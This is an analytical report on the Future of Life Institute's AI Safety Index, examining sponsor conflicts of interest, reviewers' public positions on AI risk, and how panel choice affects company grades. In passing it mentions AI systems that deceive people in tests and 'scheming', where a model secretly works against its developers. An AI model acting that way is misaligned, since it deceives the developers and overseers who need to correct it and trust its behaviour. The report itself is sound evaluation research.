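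FLI now refuses money from AI companies, and its policy specifically names xAI. But Elon Musk, who later founded xAI and now runs it, paid for FLI's first programme of research grants. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 for research proposals, describes the 2015 round as the first part of a $10 million programme funded by Musk.

Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, has served on its board since it began and has donated to it. An undated biography on a Singapore government website describes him as a former investor director of DeepMind, an active angel investor and a board member of the Center for AI Safety. FLI says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. FLI's finances page does not list the directors' shareholdings or outside jobs, so readers cannot use it to check for current ties to graded companies.

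Gratitude to Musk might raise xAI's grade and Tallinn's past role might raise Google DeepMind's, while FLI's campaigns could lower both. In July 2026 xAI came seventh with an F and Google DeepMind came third with a C. Neither grade looks like favouritism, although it is impossible to know what grades the companies would have received under a different sponsor.

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers directors, officers, committee members and staff. Directors and committee members must disclose a possible conflict and leave the room while their colleagues decide whether one exists. If it does, they must also stay out of the final discussion and vote on the transaction. The board keeps minutes that name the person and record the decision.

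A scorecard could use the same procedure but would need a different definition of conflict. FLI's policy is meant to protect FLI from insiders who might profit at its expense, so it defines a conflict as an interest that competes with FLI's own. Under this definition, a reviewer who gave low grades to help FLI's campaigns would have no conflict. A scorecard's policy would need to protect the accuracy of the grades, including from the sponsor, and to cover reviewers, whom FLI's policy does not mention.

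### Possible safeguards

The easiest change would be to remove the sponsor's own campaigns from the indicators. FLI could replace the statement indicator with one that asks under what conditions each company has promised to stop developing a model. Z.ai's chief executive would still get credit for supporting a ban, and other companies could get credit for promises they made elsewhere. FLI could also publish which companies answered the survey without grading them on whether they did, since reviewers would see the missing answers anyway. These changes would make the results slightly less comparable with the last two editions.

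Reviewers could also help choose the remaining indicators. Since FLI added only two for July 2026, it could send the panel a list of proposed changes before collecting evidence and let a majority reject any of them. Volunteers could manage a vote on a short list, even though they may not want to redesign the whole Index every six months. The grading sheets already have an optional space for comments on FLI's method and on how reviewers weighted the indicators. If FLI required rough weights and published the averages, readers could calculate how much an indicator like the statement mattered.

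These changes would do little if the sponsor picked reviewers who shared its priorities, because such a panel would probably approve the sponsor's indicators. A separate body should therefore choose the reviewers. FLI could ask a science academy or a group of universities to appoint them, and agree not to veto anyone who passed the conflict check. The appointing body would also need to be free of FLI grants, which may be hard to arrange because FLI gives away more than $26 million a year.

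That body would have to decide what to do about grantees. Barring everyone who leads an organisation with a recent FLI grant would have removed Revanur, the only full-time advocate on the July 2026 panel, and Russell, one of its best-known scientists. A less drastic rule would bar people whose organisations depend on FLI's funding and require everyone else to publish how much their organisations received. FLI could also promise not to fund a reviewer's organisation during the reviewer's term or for a year afterwards, so that no reviewer would have a grant application pending while grading.

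FLI should also not see who gave which grade. It keeps individual grades from the public, but it calculates the averages and so presumably sees each reviewer's grades. A grantee who wants to grade OpenAI generously therefore has to expect that their funder will know. An accounting firm or a university office could collect the grades and give FLI only the averages and the comments, with the names removed. This would cost little and protect strict and lenient reviewers equally.

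Before publication, the panel should approve the key findings and recommendations, and any reviewer who disagrees should be able to add a short note. Reviewers might also catch mistakes, such as the one in the July 2026 summary, where FLI wrote that no company exceeded a C- for Existential Safety when the highest grade was a D+. FLI could still campaign on the results, but should do so in a separate press release and disclose its role whenever it mentions one of its statements.

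With its reserves, FLI could go further and hand the Index to a separate organisation with its own board and a fixed grant for, say, five years. The new organisation could then drop an indicator or publish a high grade without risking next year's budget. FLI would lose control of a project that gets its concerns into the news, and the new organisation would have to build its own staff and reputation. It would also need to find other funding before the grant ran out, or it would become as dependent on FLI as any other grantee.

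## Handling reviewers' public views on AI risk

Even an organisation that runs no campaigns would have to appoint reviewers who had already taken public positions on AI risk. Most of the Index's reviewers have done so by signing open letters, which outsiders can look up.

### What the reviewers have signed

Four statements matter most. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no law or pause. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence,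 and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated that demand in March 2026.

| Reviewer | Pause letter (2023) | Extinction statement (2023) | Superintelligence Statement (2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Stuart Russell | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| David Krueger | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Sharon Li | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
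| Tegan Maharaj | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Robert Trager | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Yi Zeng | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Sneha Revanur | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Jessica Newman | – | – | – | – |

A tick marks a confirmed signature. A dash means that no signature was confirmed, not that the person refused to sign. Some people marked with a dash may have signed, especially the pause letter or the Superintelligence Statement, which each have tens of thousands of signatories. PR Newswire (2023) reported Bengio's signature on the pause letter, and Hardin names both Bengio and Russell as signatories of the 2025 statement. Anyone repeating the check should search by name rather than affiliation, because several reviewers have changed jobs since 2023. Trager, for example, signed the extinction statement as a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles.

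Ten of the eleven reviewers have signed at least one of the four statements, including all seven members of the July 2026 panel. Those ten filled 25 of the 28 seats. Five of the seven (Krueger, Li, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell) endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published three months before they received the grading sheets. Most of the panel had therefore publicly backed a ban on something that several of the graded companies say they want to build.

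Newman has the least pronounced record, with no confirmed signature. Kasirzadeh, Trager and Zeng have signed only the extinction statement, which commits them to a concern but not to any particular policy. Revanur is not listed as a signatory of that statement, but her position is public. In October 2023 her organisation, then called Encode Justice, published a joint letter with FLI that called for three US policies on current and future harms from AI.

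### What a signature can tell a reader

The public statements a reviewer has signed are an imprecise guide to their views on AI risk. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he signed the extinction and superintelligence statements but not the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed. He also thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A sponsor that checked only the pause letter for his name would have wrongly concluded that he was unconcerned about AI risk.

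People who sign a public statement may disagree with parts of it, or with the organisation behind it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) warns that its explanations do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Russell described the Superintelligence Statement, which asks for a "prohibition", as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A reviewer who shares this reading may credit a company for such measures, while one who wants development to stop may not.

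The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published some reviewers' comments next to the grades. In the first edition, Krueger called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders think AI could end humanity "have no strategy to avert such a fate". Krueger (2026) goes further and ranks extinction above other problems in the title of an essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. In the December 2025 edition, Maharaj commented on harm that has already happened. She said that ten years ago, a forecast of chatbots that spy on people, encourage children to kill themselves and cause psychosis would have sounded like "a paranoid fever dream".

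Both are very worried about AI, but they may want different things from a company. The reviewers' anonymous comments from July 2026 show a similar difference. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer thought the usual definition of dangerous capabilities "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Another doubted that alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, should be a company's main safety strategy, because in cases of psychosis and suicide the model may be too agreeable. Several others focused on the danger of losing control of future systems. Members of a panel can therefore disagree even if they have all signed the same letter.

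Reviewers who signed the extinction statement share that position with the heads of some of the companies they grade. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, while leaders from Meta had not when the center announced it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic received the three highest grades.

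That pattern could mean that reviewers favour companies whose leaders share their fears, that leaders who take the risk seriously spend more on safety, or that the largest labs publish more. Two co-founders of xAI also signed, and xAI got an F in July 2026, so sharing the panel's views is not enough to earn a good grade.

### Compared with other AI researchers

Whether the panel is unusually worried depends on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 78% of 111 surveyed AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Nine of the eleven Index reviewers signed the extinction statement. Signing a public letter takes more conviction than answering a survey, but the reviewers do not look like a fringe on this question.

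The reviewers differ more from their colleagues on what to do about the risk. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About 70% of them opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) until there are ways to control it fully. At least five members of the July 2026 panel support a ban on superintelligence. If the other 30% of survey respondents would also support such a ban, seven respondents drawn at random would include five or more supporters only about 3% of the time.

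This comparison has a weakness, because the two proposals differ. Superintelligence goes well beyond human-level AI, so a researcher could support a ban on building it while opposing a halt to research on human-level AI. The true share of potential supporters may therefore be well above 30%. If it were 50%, a panel with at least five supporters would be unremarkable, since a random panel would have that many 23% of the time.

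AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more. A representative panel would need to include both people who consider the risk remote and people who consider it alarmingly high.

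Nobody can place the Index's reviewers on that scale, because FLI doesn't publish their estimates with the grades. Which group they should resemble is also debatable. Most AI researchers do not study safety practices, and people with strong feelings about a survey's subject may be more likely to answer it. The general public is another possible comparison. In FLI's March 2026 poll of likely US voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. That is close to the panel's five out of seven, although FLI commissioned the poll while campaigning for the ban.

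Based on the available evidence, the reviewers are probably more worried about AI risk than a typical AI researcher and considerably more supportive of prohibition, though how much more worried they are is unknown.

### Is a strong opinion a conflict of interest?

A reviewer who has said for years that no company can control superintelligent AI may grade a company's plan for doing so too harshly, for two reasons. A good grade would make the reviewer look inconsistent, and a reviewer who expects every plan to fail may look harder for flaws than for strengths. Keeping individual grades confidential reduces the first risk but not the second.

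Existential Safety is the domain most exposed to both. In Risk Assessment, reviewers often start from facts that anyone can check. For example, no company ran controlled trials to measure how much its July 2026 flagship model helps people do harm. Reviewers would have to accept that whatever their views on AI risk, even if they disagreed about how much it matters. In Existential Safety, a reviewer must first decide how dangerous future systems are likely to be and how good a plan would have to be. Reviewers with established views on AI risk may have answered both questions before they start grading.

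In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the December 2025 grades, Russell asked for proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, as with nuclear reactors. He complained that they instead admit risks of between one in ten and one in three. A one-in-ten risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times his limit. Every company fails by that standard, and the differences between the best and the worst matter little.

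Another reviewer might agree that a 1% annual risk is intolerable but still give a much better grade to a company that had reduced the risk to 0.1%. Both reviewers would be reading the evidence correctly, and there is no established limit they could consult. It is not public whether Russell grades this domain or, if he does, whether he applies his limit.

A counterargument is that these views reflect expertise, and Field's survey offers some support for this. Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. A sponsor that insisted on unconcerned reviewers might therefore get people who had never looked closely at the subject.

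However, the survey can't show that studying AI safety makes people worried. People who are already worried are more likely to read about it, and those who find the basic argument unconvincing have little reason to spend a career on it. Either study or this self-selection could explain why well-read people are worried, but their worry is good evidence about AI only if study caused it.

Nobody would reject a food inspector for believing that salmonella is dangerous. The comparison with AI reviewers works better for the harms that Maharaj described, some of which have already reached the courts, than for loss of control over superintelligent AI. The belief about salmonella is based on recorded infections, and there are no past cases of losing control over superintelligent AI to provide similar evidence.

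#### The argument in medicine

Medical researchers have had the same dispute about experts who write treatment guidelines. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argue that institutions should distinguish beliefs and personal experience from conflicts of interest. Everyone has beliefs, and people can't give them up the way they can sell shares or turn down a fee. If institutions treated every strong belief as a conflict, they would exclude people whose perspective they need and pay too little attention to financial ties.

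In *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018), Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth reply that non-financial interests can also distort judgment and harm people. They add that these interests are often hard to separate from financial ones, and that an interest can matter even if it is difficult to manage.

For the Index, Bero and Grundy's position fits a professor who has signed a letter and has nothing to gain from its success. The reply fits Revanur and Krueger better, because both lead campaigning organisations. A form that covered only opinions or only money would leave out relevant information. A sponsor should balance signatories with reviewers who hold other views, and have reviewers declare campaigning posts as interests.

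The US National Academies' 2003 policy on committees, since replaced, set a workable limit on members' opinions. Like the IPCC, it distinguished bias from conflict of interest, and it did not normally disqualify anyone for a point of view. It made an exception for people so committed to a position that they were unwilling, or reasonably seemed unwilling, to consider evidence against it.

A scorecard's sponsor could ask every candidate what a company would have to publish to get a B from them for Existential Safety. Someone who can't imagine any such evidence should not grade that domain. Russell would pass because he has named a specific requirement, but the sponsor would also learn from his answer that he may not distinguish much between companies that are all far from meeting it. A sceptic who would give every company an A because they think the danger is imaginary would not pass, and neither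 would someone who would give every company an F. Nothing a company published would change either person's grades.

FLI concedes that its reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgments. So far it has responded by seeking reviewers with a wider range of expertise and from more regions of the world. It does not mention seeking a wider range of opinions about risk, and it has added three more signatories of the extinction statement, Zeng, Li and Trager.

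### Mistral and open weights

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objects to an opinion about open-source AI that the four statements don't measure. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can run the models themselves and train them further for their own purposes. Mistral argues that this lets customers build in the safety controls they need. It also regards openness as a safeguard against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

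The objection has some basis. One indicator in the Current Harms domain covers whether a company prevents people from using fine-tuning to disable a model's safeguards. Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the weights. In December 2025, FLI also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. Equally careful reviewers could disagree about some, but not all, of the evidence on Mistral.

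| Evidence about Mistral | Reviewer who distrusts open weights | Reviewer who favours open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can remove safeguards by fine-tuning | A serious flaw that Mistral can't correct after release | Mainly the customer's responsibility, and the price of letting customers add safeguards |
| Outsiders can examine the models | Helpful, but too late to prevent a dangerous release | A check on the company that its closed rivals don't allow |
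| Poor results on safety benchmarks | A failure | A failure, though some customers may add their own controls |
| No published safety framework | A failure | A failure |
| No public whistleblowing policy | A failure | A failure |

The last two rows have nothing to do with open weights, since a company can publish both its models and a safety framework, as Meta has. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and each got a C- for Current Harms, while Mistral got an F. Even if reviewers sympathetic to open weights had given Mistral full marks on the fine-tuning indicator, its overall score of 0.33 would have risen by only about 0.08 points, assuming all nine indicators in the domain count equally, and it would still have trailed DeepSeek.

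It is also unclear from the reviewers' standing views which column they belong in. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which five of them endorsed, opposes AI monopolies that concentrate power, and Mistral makes almost the same argument for openness. But the declaration also calls for human operators to be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, which no company can do for copies of a model on other people's computers, so a reviewer could cite either principle. FLI lists concentration of power among the harms its benchmarks fail to capture, so a reviewer who wanted to give Mistral credit on this point would find little evidence in the sheet.

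#### When the company disagrees about the risk

Mistral has a stronger case against FLI's criticism that its leaders play down extreme risks and sometimes dismiss them. One Information Sharing indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and raise them with outsiders. A reviewer who thinks those risks are serious will consider Mistral's attitude irresponsible, while one who thinks they are remote may believe that Mistral's leaders are saying what they believe and that their rivals are exaggerating.

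To apply this indicator as FLI has written it, the second reviewer would have to mark Mistral down for an opinion the reviewer shares. The choice of reviewer could decide whether Mistral gets credit or blame for this evidence, but not for the missing safety framework.

FLI could avoid the problem by asking whether leaders explain their view of the risk and give reasons for it. A company could then do well by publishing evidence that the danger is small, and would do badly if it issued dire warnings without evidence. Mistral might still get a poor grade, but it would have less reason to blame the reviewers' beliefs.

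### Ways to handle opinions

Scientific bodies usually prefer to handle reviewers' public views by balancing the panel, which works best when the panel is large. With only seven seats, a sponsor can't balance views on extinction, present harms, open weights and regulation all at once, especially if it also wants lawyers and auditors. The sponsor must also decide what balance means. If most experts are at least somewhat concerned, equal numbers of worried and unworried reviewers would overrepresent the unworried, while a panel that mirrored the field might have only one or two unworried reviewers. Mirroring the field is easier to defend, provided the sponsor states which survey of experts it used.

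**Adding a sceptic to the panel** is a simpler version of the same idea, but it is hard to find one who knows the subject and has no conflict of interest. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, would have been an obvious candidate in 2023, when he did not sign the extinction statement. But he worked at Meta, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted, and Meta is one of the graded companies.

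Sceptics who take AI seriously but reject the panel's preferred policies are more promising. The policy analyst Dean Ball criticised the Superintelligence Statement because he could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasted until developers had proved their systems safe. According to Mowshowitz, Ball also feared that enforcing the ban would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, and preferred gradual, practical improvements. Someone with those views could judge whether a company's safeguards work and would have no stake in showing that a ban is necessary.

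One sceptic among seven reviewers has a seventh of the influence on an average grade, or less if FLI assigns the sceptic to few domains. The sceptic's written reasons may be more useful than the grade. But while published comments remain anonymous, readers could not tell whether a dissenting remark came from a determined opponent of the panel's views or from someone who broadly shares them.

**Published statements of view** would give readers better information than a search through old petitions. Before seeing the evidence, each reviewer could answer the same few questions in a paragraph or two:

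- How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years?
- Should governments ban or pause any kind of AI development?
- Does releasing a model's weights generally make people safer?
- What would a company have to do to earn a B for Existential Safety?

Reviewers who don't like giving probabilities could answer the first question in words. The answers would show, for instance, that readers can infer little from Trager's single signature about whether he wants a ban, and Newman could explain a position that no petition records. A sponsor could also notice, before Mistral noticed, that everyone on its panel agreed about open weights.

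If reviewers' statements about AI risk are published, companies could quote them to dismiss a bad grade without addressing the reasons for it. Some reviewers might give bland answers to protect their relations with a government or an employer. Reviewers might also feel bound by what they had written. Asking them for a statement before each edition of the scorecard, and inviting changes, would make it easier for them to change their minds.

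**Standards fixed in advance** reduce the effect of reviewers' opinions most directly, because they leave fewer decisions to each reviewer. The current scale for Existential Safety still depends on a forecast. A conditional standard would require less forecasting. Any company that says it intends to build superintelligence would have to publish what would make it stop, who would decide and how outsiders could check. A reviewer who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away could apply that rule as easily as one who expects it next year.

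FLI came close to a conditional standard in December 2025, when it told companies to either present a credible plan for controlling such systems or make clear that they did not intend to build them. Under a conditional standard, a company that credibly promised not to build such systems would be exempt from some of the requirements instead of failing them. Mistral could then decide whether to make that promise, and reviewers would grade how convincing it was.

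Whoever writes fixed standards decides which concerns count, so a sponsor could build its own opinion into them before any reviewer saw them. An expert who is worried about AI risk and one who is sceptical of it should therefore draft the Existential Safety scale together and test it on a past edition's evidence. If the two still gave Anthropic very different grades, the sponsor would know which lines of the scale to rewrite.

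Finally, a sponsor could ask reviewers not to comment publicly on the graded companies from the time they receive the evidence until the grades are released. A reviewer who has just attacked a company in an interview will find it harder to give that company a better grade than expected. The rule should not cover AI risk in general, because experts who had to stop speaking about their subject for a month every six months would probably decline to serve. Axios reported in its article on the July 2026 grades that Russell had warned a UN conference that month about AI systems that deceive people in tests. A rule limited to comments on the graded companies would have allowed that warning.

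## Testing how far the choice of reviewers changes the grades

Reviewers' ties and opinions matter most if a different panel would have produced different results. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the July 2026 edition with other reviewers. They can, however, use the published scores to calculate how differently a reviewer would have to grade to change a company's rank or letter grade. For most pairs of adjacent companies, a replacement reviewer would have to disagree sharply with their predecessor to reverse the order. Letter grades would change more easily than the ranking.

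### The arithmetic of one seat

The overall score is the average of six domain averages. Suppose *n* reviewers grade every domain, and FLI replaces one of them with someone who grades a company one full point higher in each domain, such as a B instead of a C. Each domain average rises by 1/*n*, and so does the overall score. The increase is 0.14 points with seven reviewers and 0.33 with three, the minimum FLI set for a domain in December 2025. If the new reviewer grades only one domain, the overall score rises by a sixth as much, 0.02 or 0.06 points.

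Replacing a reviewer can make two neighbouring companies swap places only if the new reviewer is more generous to the lower company, relative to the higher one, than the old reviewer was. Adding a point to both companies' scores leaves the gap between them unchanged. The table gives the relative shift needed for a swap, in points, if it applies in all six domains.

| Neighbouring companies | Gap in July 2026 | Shift needed from one reviewer of seven | Shift needed from one reviewer of three |
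|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28) | 0.38 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2.01) | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta (1.32) | 0.69 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Meta and Z.ai (0.88) | 0.44 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI (0.65) | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| xAI and DeepSeek (0.47) | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Mistral (0.33) | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

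Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied. If one of the seven reviewers had given Alibaba Cloud one more point in one domain, it would have been ahead.

Google DeepMind and Meta are at the other extreme. If the departing reviewer's grades matched Google DeepMind's 0.69-point lead over Meta, a replacement on a panel of seven could erase that lead only by grading Meta about 4.1 points higher in every domain, roughly an A+ against an F. On a panel of three, the replacement would have to grade Meta about 1.4 points higher, such as a B- against a D+. A reviewer might do that in one domain, but is unlikely to do it in all six.

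If the whole panel were replaced, each new reviewer would need to differ from the current panel only by the gap between two companies' scores to close it. Seven new reviewers who each scored Meta 0.7 points higher relative to Google DeepMind than the current panel did would reverse the two companies' order. A view shared by the whole panel can therefore change the grades far more than one reviewer's unusual opinion.

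The letter grades are easier to change than the companies' ranking. FLI rounds scores down to the next letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. If six people graded each domain and one of them had graded Anthropic one step higher throughout (a B instead of a B-, for example), its score would have risen by at least 0.05, enough for a B-. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reported in its headline that no company was graded above a C+.

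OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. One of six reviewers could have raised it to a C+ by giving it one more point in one domain. The Future of Life Institute reports this grade inconsistently, as a C in its scorecard and a C+ in the text of its results.

### Strict panels and selective ones

If a panel takes half a point off every grade, the ranking stays the same. Reviewers' general alarm about AI could therefore help explain why no company does well on the Index, but it can't by itself explain why Anthropic scores higher than Mistral. The ranking changes when reviewers hold a view that affects some companies' grades more than others, such as distrust of open weights.

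In their July 2026 comments, reviewers explicitly criticised only Anthropic for its military work, according to the Future of Life Institute, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have also sought defence partnerships. A panel less concerned about military work might have given Anthropic a better grade for Current Harms, and a more concerned panel might have given all six companies lower grades.

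The other view concerns Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no safety framework but still got a D- in that domain, partly for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic". If the whole panel had given both companies an F with no credit, each would have lost between 0.12 and 0.17 points, and both would still have finished ahead of xAI.

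More generally, if every reviewer changes a company's grade by a full letter in one domain, its overall score moves by 0.17 points. Only two of the eight gaps in the table are smaller than that. A shared opinion would have to affect several domains, or one domain by much more than a letter, to rearrange much of the ranking.

#### The floor at F

An F is worth zero, the lowest score a reviewer can give, so a strict panel can't lower a weak company's grades as much as a strong company's. The next table treats the July 2026 domain letters as if they were exact averages and lowers each by one full letter, stopping at zero.

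| Company | Average of its six published letters | Average if every letter were one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 |

The top three companies each lose a full point, so the gaps between them don't change, while the bottom three become indistinguishable. Small gaps at the bottom of the Index may therefore understate how differently reviewers judge those companies, because a reviewer who thinks one company is poor and another is much worse may have to give both an F.

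When grades are near F, a uniformly stricter panel can change how companies rank, because an F can't go any lower. A company with a C in one domain and an F in another averages 1.0, the same as a company with a D in both. If a panel lowers every grade by one letter, the first company averages 0.5 and the second averages zero.

The published letters also hide differences between averages just above zero. Z.ai has a higher overall score than Alibaba Cloud, even though Alibaba Cloud's letters are at least as good in every domain and better in Governance & Accountability. This is possible because the Future of Life Institute rounds averages to letters, and an F covers every average below 0.7. Z.ai received an F in three domains. If all three averages had been zero, its overall score could not have reached 0.72, but it was 0.88. At least one reviewer must therefore have graded Z.ai above an F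 in a domain where the scorecard shows an F.

### The missing number of graders

Most of these calculations depend on how many people graded each domain, which FLI does not publish. Since not every reviewer graded every domain, at least one domain had fewer than seven graders.

Risk Assessment probably had five or seven graders, judging by OpenAI's score of 2.54, as reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Each letter grade is worth a number with one decimal place, so the total of the reviewers' grades must also have one decimal place. Five graders with a total of 12.7 have an average of exactly 2.54, and seven with a total of 17.8 have an average that rounds to it. No possible total gives 2.54 with three, four or six graders. The reported score may be wrong, though, since the same article mixes up the places of Z.ai and DeepSeek.

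One of FLI's key findings was that OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment. But Anthropic also got a C+ there, so its average was at least 2.3 and OpenAI's lead was at most 0.24 points. With five graders, replacing one reviewer with another who scored the gap between the two companies 1.2 points differently could have erased even the largest possible lead.

For the other five domains, an outsider can't tell whether the column for seven graders or the one for three is more accurate. This matters most in Existential Safety, where the grades depend heavily on forecasts. If only three people graded that domain, each controlled a third of the result.

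### What past changes of panel can explain

DeepSeek's scores rose and then fell as the Index's panel changed between editions, which could be read as evidence that the choice of reviewers affects the grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek scored 0.37 in July 2025. In December, after Li and Zeng had joined the panel, it scored between 1.00 and 1.17. By July 2026, Newman and Hadfield-Menell had left, Trager had joined, and DeepSeek's score had fallen to 0.47.

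If everyone graded every domain and the six reviewers from July 2025 gave the same grades in December, Li and Zeng would have had to give DeepSeek an average of 2.9, almost a B, to raise its score to 1.00. That seems unlikely when the other reviewers were giving the company failing grades. The continuing reviewers probably raised their grades, perhaps because of new evidence or the summaries of Chinese regulation that FLI had added.

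The later fall is just as hard to attribute to reviewer turnover. Even if Trager gave DeepSeek only Fs, Newman and Hadfield-Menell would have had to give it an average of about 2.4 in December for their departure to explain the fall. Turnover could explain more of it if only three or four people graded each domain, which is another reason to want to know how many did.

Changes in rank between editions need similar care. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's scores for the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other. With three graders per domain, one reviewer could have moved the eighth company to fourth by giving it an extra point in every domain. Meta rose from sixth to fourth by July 2026, but it started from a near tie. Its current lead of 0.44 points over Z.ai is much firmer.

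### Rankings from other scorecards

Other scorecards give a rough idea of how different graders judge the same companies. Their rankings can be compared using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *N* companies without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings.

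Five of the companies in the July 2026 Index also appear in the SaferAI ratings by Stelling and colleagues. The two rankings of these five differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σ*d*²) is 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. The Foundation Model Transparency Index shares eight companies with the Index. AI Lab Watch (2025) allows a comparison closer in time, because its scores were current as of July 13, 2025, four days after the Index's panel finished grading the July 2025 edition.

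| Scorecard | Edition of the Index | Shared companies | Rank correlation | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, December 2025 | July 2026 | 5 | 0.90 | Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | 0.79 | DeepSeek is fourth of the eight instead of seventh |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | July 2025 | 6 | 0.89 | Google DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI, and Meta ahead of xAI |

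Anthropic comes first among the shared companies every time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the next two places except in SaferAI's ratings, where Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind, which comes fourth. Only an unusual panel would put Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind near the bottom of the Index.

The lower places are much less settled. Among Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral alone, the correlation with the transparency index drops from 0.79 to 0.20. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points out of 100, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* gives Meta 31 and Mistral 18. DeepSeek, next to last on the Index, narrowly beats Meta on transparency, and xAI drops to last of the five.

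The scorecards also differ greatly in how high they score the same company. Anthropic got 34% of the possible points from SaferAI and 27% from AI Lab Watch, but its Index score of 2.66 is 62% of the maximum of 4.3. The scales are not equivalent, but a reader who saw only one scorecard would get a very different impression of how much the leading company has left to do, depending on which one it was.

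#### Disagreement need not come from the graders

SaferAI's order differs from the Index's partly because its ratings cover only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues write that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They regard the scorecards as complementary. Their ratings also cover an Anthropic policy from May 2025 that the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings, according to the Future of Life Institute.

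AI Lab Watch gave 21% of the total weight to preventing "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, while the Index has no separate domain for it. No company scored above 8% in that category.

The transparency index's ranking has changed a lot even though the index has no review panel. Wan and colleagues report that, among the six companies included in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the research team rewrote the indicators and the companies changed what they disclosed. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher, so part of each score reflects the effort a company put into the exercise.

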